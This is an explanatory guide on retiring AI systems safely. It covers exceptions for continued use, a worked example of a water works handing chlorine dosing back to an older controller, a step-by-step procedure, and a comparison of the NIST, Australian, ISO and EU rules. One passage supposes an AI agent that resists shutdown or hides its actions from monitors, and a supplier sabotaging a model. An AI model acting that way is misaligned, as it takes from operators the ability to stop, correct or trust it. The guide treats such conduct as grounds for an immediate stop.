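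The harm rate is also very uncertain. A retired admiral told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, so an error in an intelligence summary could contribute to someone's death. But analysts working with another model, or with Excel, would make errors too, so the formula should use the extra harm from Claude compared with whatever would replace it. Nobody has published an estimate of that.

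The test also takes the reason for the stop as given, so it can't settle whether the department should have removed Claude in the first place. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, which are also hard to inspect. If so, keeping it would have added almost no harm, and a longer phase-out would have been safe.

### Do exceptions reward dependence?

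If an exception requires that no alternative exists, the deployer that prepared least is the most likely to qualify, because a company that paid for a backup has to stop its system while a competitor without one may keep running. Suppose a backup costs €20,000 a year and an order to stop comes once every ten years on average. A company that skips the backup saves an average of €200,000 between orders, and if the exception is free, it loses nothing when the order arrives.

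The Pentagon's experience gives this objection some support. Michael told reporters that relying on only one model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the ban because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models.

Refusing an exception is a poor way to punish bad planning. If a hospital saved €200,000 by not building a fallback, an immediate stop would harm its patients and may not affect the managers responsible. It is better to let the essential function continue and make the deployer pay for it. The approval can require the deployer to build the fallback before the exception ends and to pay a fee larger than its savings, in this case more than €200,000. A fee puts little pressure on a government department, since the money only moves from one public budget to another. Publishing the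 exception and reporting on progress to the legislature would put more pressure on it.

This does not fully answer the objection. A deployer may reach the end date without a working fallback, having guessed correctly that no official will risk patients' lives to enforce the deadline. Intermediate deadlines help, because an official who learns after a month that nothing has happened can still send in outside engineers. It is more reliable to require a tested fallback before anyone depends on the system, as the proposal for safe fallback rules would.

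### When no exception should apply

A system that an attacker or a hostile supplier may control should not get an exception. Its past record no longer helps to estimate the harm rate, because the attacker can wait until a failure would do the most damage. Safeguards that rely on the system's own logs may also fail, since the attacker may have altered the logs.

The Pentagon originally argued that Anthropic might sabotage Claude in the middle of an operation. If officials believed that, it was reckless to keep using Claude in a war for another six months. Judge Lin noted that the department had also continued to negotiate a contract with the company, which was hard to reconcile with such a fear. The danger that the appeals court accepted, a refusal during an operation, is more consistent with a phase-out. An analyst sees a refusal at once and can often do the task another way, but sabotage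 can remain hidden until people have acted on the false result.

An AI agent that resists shutdown or hides its actions from monitors should not get an exception. Every exception assumes that the operator can end it, and such an agent has given the operator reason to doubt this. A system that could cause a catastrophe, even an unlikely one, should not get an exception either, because low average harm is not enough to justify that risk. Nor should an exception cover a use that the law bans outright.

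When an operator refuses an exception, the compromised system loses control immediately, but the process it was running can continue if something else can take over. An aircraft with a hacked autopilot still has to land, so the crew should disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. A hospital can disconnect a compromised AI controller from an insulin pump and let the pump deliver a safe fixed rate until a nurse takes over. If nothing else can take over, the operator has to choose between leaving the compromised system in control and stopping the process, with very little information and serious danger either way.

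## How to carry out a decommissioning

An operator rarely has to make that choice if a fallback is ready and the staff have practised using it. Most of the work of decommissioning therefore comes before the system is switched off. The same steps apply in an emergency, but in a different order.

| Step | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. List what feeds the system and what depends on it | The stop disables a function nobody knew about |
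| 2. Name who may stop the system and who may restart it | Staff wait for permission while harm grows |
| 3. Set triggers, the measurable conditions for a stop | People argue over whether a fault is serious enough |
| 4. Test the fallback under real load | The fallback fails the first time anyone needs it |
| 5. Notify users | People go on relying on a service that has ended |
| 6. Stop new work | The system starts tasks it cannot finish |
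| 7. Finish, cancel or hand over current work | Tasks stay half done, or someone does them twice |
| 8. Copy the logs | Later steps destroy the evidence |
| 9. Transfer control | Nobody controls the process for a while |
| 10. Confirm a safe state by measuring it | Staff leave while the process is drifting into danger |
| 11. Revoke credentials | The old system, or an intruder using its access, acts later |
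| 12. Watch for delayed effects | Harm appears after everyone has stopped looking |
| 13. Set conditions for any restart | The fault returns along with the system |

### A water works

This example uses an invented water works that treats 500 cubic metres of river water an hour. An AI controller sets the chlorine dose every five minutes, normally at 2 milligrams per litre (mg/l). About half of the chlorine reacts with impurities, and the rest stays in the water and kills germs in a contact tank, where the water spends at least 40 minutes and an hour on average. Chlorine at the tank's outlet should be between 0.8 and 1.2 mg/l, and water with less than 0.5 or more than 2.0 mg/l must not reach customers. All numbers in this example are illustrative and not suitable for running a real plant.

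The controller's supplier is ending support, so the works is going back to its previous method, a simple controller that doses in proportion to water flow and slowly corrects the dose using the outlet reading.

The worst way to retire the AI would be to cut the power to the dosing pump, because river water would keep flowing and reach customers without disinfectant. Freezing the pump's speed would also be unsafe. The pump adds 1,000 grams of chlorine an hour to 500 cubic metres of water, a dose of 2 mg/l. If the flow halved at night, the dose would double to 4 mg/l and the outlet reading would rise to about 3 mg/l. In the safe state, the old controller doses the water and the readings stay within the limits.

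### Preparing the switch

*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a European training course on AI and personal data, distinguishes upstream dependencies, such as data feeds, from downstream ones, such as programs that use the system's output. In its example of a missed dependency, customers still get false alarms from a retired fraud detector because one connection stayed on.

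At the water works, staff compare the controller's manual with two weeks of network traffic and find that the AI also orders the chlorine. The works uses 24 kilograms a day and has 240 in stock. If nobody took over the ordering, the chlorine would run out ten days after the switch, even if the switch had seemed to go perfectly.

The operations manager decides whether and when to retire the AI. In an emergency, any shift operator may remove the AI from control without asking permission, but only the manager may put it back. An unnecessary switch to a tested fallback does little harm, whereas restoring a faulty controller could make people ill.

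For the emergency trigger, staff use meters on the chlorine and water pipes, which show the actual dose immediately and do not depend on the AI. The outlet reading is too slow because the water there received its chlorine at least 40 minutes earlier. An alarm sounds if, for five minutes, the metered dose differs by more than 1 mg/l from the old controller's calculation.

The planned retirement then takes eight weeks.

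| Week | What happens | Pass | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff list dependencies, name decision-makers, set triggers and give notice | Every network connection has a known purpose and owner | Trace the rest first |
| 2–3 | The old controller calculates doses but does not control the pump | Within 0.3 mg/l of the AI's dose in 95% of readings | Adjust it and repeat |
| 4 | The old controller runs the pump for 72 hours with the AI disconnected | 99% of outlet readings between 0.8 and 1.2 mg/l, none below 0.5 or above 2.0 | Return to the AI, correct the fault and repeat |
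| 5 | Staff transfer control for good | All outlet readings between 0.8 and 1.2 mg/l for two hours | Return to the AI and investigate |
| 6–7 | Staff watch for delayed effects | No reading below 0.5 or above 2.0 mg/l, and at least five days' chlorine in stock | Correct the fault and restart the two weeks |
| 8 | Staff archive the records, wipe the AI's computers and write a report | Archived files open on another computer, and old passwords no longer work | Delay the wiping |

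The old controller can meet a 95 percent threshold and still fail when the chlorine dose matters most. Two weeks contain 4,032 five-minute readings, so the threshold allows it to disagree with the AI in about 200 of them, or nearly 17 hours. Those hours might all fall during one storm, when mud and leaves in the river use up more chlorine. Staff should therefore find out what was happening whenever the two controllers disagreed.

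The live test may not include a storm at all. If storms come at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance of at least one during a 72-hour test is

1 − e^(−3/30) ≈ 10 percent.

Even the two-week watch has only a 37 percent chance of including a storm, so the works should also feed the old controller recorded data from past storms and check the doses it calculates. This test isn't as good as a real storm, because a recording cannot show how the water would have responded to a different dose. If no storm comes during the watch, staff should check the readings closely during the next storm.

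### Switching over

The staff choose a weekday morning, when two operators and an engineer are present. They first stop the AI from placing orders and from retraining itself on new data. Two chlorine orders are still open, so they keep one and cancel the other. The cancellation is a compensating action, so they wait for the supplier to confirm it. They also copy the logs to a separate machine.

An operator then turns a switch that disconnects the AI from the pump and connects the old controller. The operator confirms aloud that the handover is complete. Because the AI is working properly, the old controller starts from the AI's last dose to avoid a sudden jump.

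Ten minutes later the outlet reading is on target at 1.0 mg/l, but it can't show whether the old controller is working, because the AI chlorinated that water. The staff wait two hours, twice the average time water spends in the tank, before they accept that the works is in a safe state. Any process with a delay needs a check that lasts longer than a mistake takes to show up.

The engineer immediately revokes the AI's permission to command the pump, then tries the old password to make sure it fails. The AI stays installed for the two-week watch so the manager can return to it if the old controller proves unreliable. Leaving it installed would be a bad idea if anyone suspected an intruder, because the intruder could get back in through a system that still had some access.

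In the last week the staff wipe the AI's computers. Deleting files is not enough, since copies can survive in backups. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the goal as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. One method is to encrypt the data from the start and destroy the keys at the end. A trained model may also have memorised personal details, so it needs the same care as the data. This is unlikely to matter for a system that deals with chlorine doses, but it would matter for a hospital's system.

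The archive has to remain usable. BLM (2011), a guide by the US Bureau of Land Management, emphasizes preserving data so that receiving systems can use it later. The staff therefore open archived files on another computer before they wipe the original.

### The same works in an emergency

Suppose instead that a faulty update makes the AI cut the chlorine dose to 0.5 mg/l at 2:00 a.m. Impurities use up all of it, leaving none to protect the water. The first badly treated water can leave the contact tank at 2:40 a.m.

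| Time | Action | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 02:05 | The dose alarm sounds | |
| 02:06 | The operator switches to the old controller | Within 2 minutes of the alarm |
| 02:08 | The operator checks the dose on the meters | 1.8 to 2.2 mg/l by 02:10, or shut the works and close the tank's outlet |
| 02:12 | The operator cuts the AI's network connection and revokes its credentials, but leaves its computer on | Old password fails |
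| 02:20 | The operator diverts the tank's outflow to waste | Before 02:40 |
| 02:30 | The operator calls the manager and the health regulator | Both answer, or call their deputies |
| From 02:40 | Staff test the water by hand and check the outlet readings | Resume supply after an hour between 0.8 and 1.2 mg/l |

This time the old controller starts at 2 mg/l, the last setting that passed a check, rather than at the AI's faulty dose. The AI's computer stays on so that an engineer can copy its working memory.

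The water that passed the pump before the change of controller still has too little chlorine. Six minutes at 500 cubic metres an hour comes to 50 cubic metres. This water mixes with the rest of the tank, so the operator has to discard much more than that. Meanwhile, customers draw on a reservoir that holds 3,000 cubic metres of treated water, enough for six hours, so the works has to resume supply or find another source by 08:20.

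The operator can do all this in 25 minutes only because staff have already installed the switch, tested the old controller and named a decision-maker. Without that preparation, one person on a night shift would have to work out a procedure within 35 minutes of the alarm.

At this point the AI is only suspended. If the manager decides to retire it, the staff still have to go through the dependencies, the open orders and the archive. If the manager wants it back in service, engineers should first find the cause, show that the corrected version no longer makes the mistake, repeat the 72-hour test with the AI in control, and issue new credentials. Airlines had to complete a similar written list of steps before the 737 MAX could return to service.

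### What the main guidance requires

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and suggestions for applying it. In item GOVERN 1.7, NIST asks organisations to retire AI systems without increasing risk. According to NIST, decommissioning policies typically cover users' concerns, business continuity, other systems that the AI system depends on or that depend on it, data retention, possible investigations and migration to a replacement. NIST also warns against deleting models indiscriminately, because a regulator or court may need them later.

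NIST includes usernames and passwords among the things an organisation may have to preserve so that someone can run the retired system again. But the organisation should keep only the passwords that open the archive, and revoke all those that give access to live equipment.

MANAGE 2.4 covers bypassing or deactivating a system that is not performing as intended. NIST's *Manage* lists five situations that may call for this, including when a system reaches the end of its life and when nobody can reduce a risk in time. It suggests regularly reviewing backup plans and the thresholds for stopping a system, analyzing the root cause afterwards, and setting criteria for redeployment. NIST is revising the framework, so these details may change.

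The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) is more specific about paperwork and computers. It contains seven criteria on decommissioning that government agencies "must" meet.

- Criterion 142: define which components the agency will shut down, disable or reuse, and why.
- Criterion 143: analyse the impact on operations, stakeholders and legal duties, which identifies dependencies, risks and any alternatives needed to keep the service going.
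- Criterion 144: tell everyone affected about the schedule, the reasons, the expected effects and the alternatives.
- Criterion 145: keep all compliance records, including those from the retirement itself, for later audits and inquiries.
- Criteria 146 and 147: disable the system's computing resources, then wipe or repurpose them so that no data remains in the cloud.
- Criterion 148: complete the documentation, record the lessons and send a final report to stakeholders.

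An agency has to finish the record-keeping under criterion 145 before it starts the wiping under criterion 147. The order matters even more for AI agents, on which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum on 4 June. The relevant part, *Decommission*, requires agencies to shut down each agent's processes, deal with its memory, and remove or repurpose its tools and logs. An agency that removed the logs without copying them could breach criterion 145. The addendum's *Introduction* adds that agents may keep their access, and even remain active, if an agency does not retire them securely and promptly. It recommends kill switches and a return to the last known safe state.

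The international standards give less guidance. ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems, has an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024). For disposal, it refers readers to two general standards for systems and software and adds only that organisations should dispose of data thoroughly, subject to retention rules. A separate clause covers the decision to retire a system when its behaviour no longer meets its requirements, and stresses the value of defining the decision process in advance.

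ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, seems to have no separate control for retiring AI systems. When NIST compared its own framework with the standard's final draft, it matched GOVERN 1.7, which covers decommissioning, to a control on operation and monitoring.

| | NIST | Australia | ISO/IEC 5338 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Upstream and downstream | Part of the impact analysis | Left to general standards |
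| Continuity of service | Backup plans, with regular review | Alternatives, where needed | Left to general standards |
| Records | Set where and for how long to keep them | Keep all compliance records | Dispose of data, subject to retention rules |
| Conditions for restart | Yes | Not in the decommissioning criteria | Not in the disposal clause |
| Test of the fallback under real load | Not specified | Not in the decommissioning criteria | Not in the disposal clause |
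| Systems that are dangerous to stop | No specific procedure | No specific procedure | Safety mentioned, but no AI-specific procedure |

The last two rows show the most serious gap. The stated aims of the Australian criteria are to prevent unauthorised access and data breaches and to maintain compliance. A water works could meet all seven criteria by wiping the AI's servers and filing a report, even if it had never tested the old controller during a storm. Its impact analysis ought to reveal the danger, but the criteria do not specify what to do about it. NIST comes closer to filling this gap by recommending contingency plans for the consequences of a stop, but it does not define a safe state or explain how to confirm one.

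This is understandable, because these documents have to cover everything from chatbots to dams. Rules for ordinary computer systems have a similar scope. GCSB's *System Decommissioning*, part of New Zealand's government security manual, bases the plan on a risk assessment and aims to avoid disrupting other systems. An organisation with a dangerous process should add the safety rules of its own industry and treat the AI guidance as a checklist for data, access and records.

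### How long to keep records in the EU

Under Article 18 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must keep the technical documentation, quality management records and declaration of conformity for ten years. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. These duties start in December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. They may cover the dosing controller, because the Act treats safety components in the water supply as high-risk.

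The ten years run from the date the system goes on the market or into service, not from its retirement. If the controller enters service in January 2028, the provider's duty to keep the documents ends in January 2038, even if the controller is still in use. A deployer that expects to use a system for a long time should therefore ask for its own copies in the contract. The copies also help if the provider goes bankrupt, a case for which the Act leaves the arrangements to each member state.

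Operators often need more than six months of logs to retire an AI system. In July, a water works that keeps only the minimum six months has no record of how the AI dosed the water last autumn, when leaves and heavy rain make the river hardest to treat. Keeping at least a full year of logs would let staff compare the old controller with the AI in every season. Operators of systems that handle personal data have a stronger reason to delete logs early, so they need a stated purpose for every extra month they keep them.

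### Evidence that the steps work

There seem to be no published figures comparing AI retirements that followed such a procedure with those that did not. The case for most of the steps comes from accidents in which someone skipped one, as when Knight Capital failed to remove old code.

Ordinary software offers some evidence that drills help. Netflix runs a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down its own servers at random during normal service, so that its engineers have to build software that keeps working when servers fail. In September 2014 Amazon had to restart many of the machines it rented to customers. Netflix reported that the restarts affected 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers and that 22 of those did not come back online, but that its service had no downtime. This evidence comes from one company's account of a single weekend. The fallback was also an identical server,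 and switching from an AI system to a different controller or to people is harder.

Retiring a system can take longer than planned, as the Pentagon's removal of Claude did, and the system's effects can outlast it. *The Algorithmic Imprint*, a 2022 study by Upol Ehsan and colleagues that NIST cites, found that an A-level grading algorithm continued to affect students, teachers and parents in Bangladesh after exam authorities dropped it in 2020. This is only one case, but it is a good reason for step 12 to include the people a system made decisions about as well as the machines it controlled.

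### Choosing the response

The table applies to the AI system, while the process that the system controls continues under the fallback, if there is one. If several rows fit, the highest one applies.

| Condition | Response | At the water works |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker may control the system, or it resists a stop | Immediate stop | Switch to the old controller and cut the AI's network connection; if the old controller fails, close the outlet and use the reservoir |
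| Harm is growing too fast for a controlled stop | Immediate stop | Switch to the old controller at 2 mg/l |
| The system has to stop, and the fallback has passed its tests | Controlled stop | Follow the eight-week plan, or only its last four weeks if the tests are recent |
| Only some functions are unsafe, and staff can separate them from the rest | Reduced operation | Let the AI recommend doses, with an operator approving each change |
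| No fallback is ready, and stopping now would do more harm than continuing | Temporary continued use, with added safeguards, written approval and an end date | Keep the AI for 14 days at most, with hourly tests by hand, while engineers repair the old controller |
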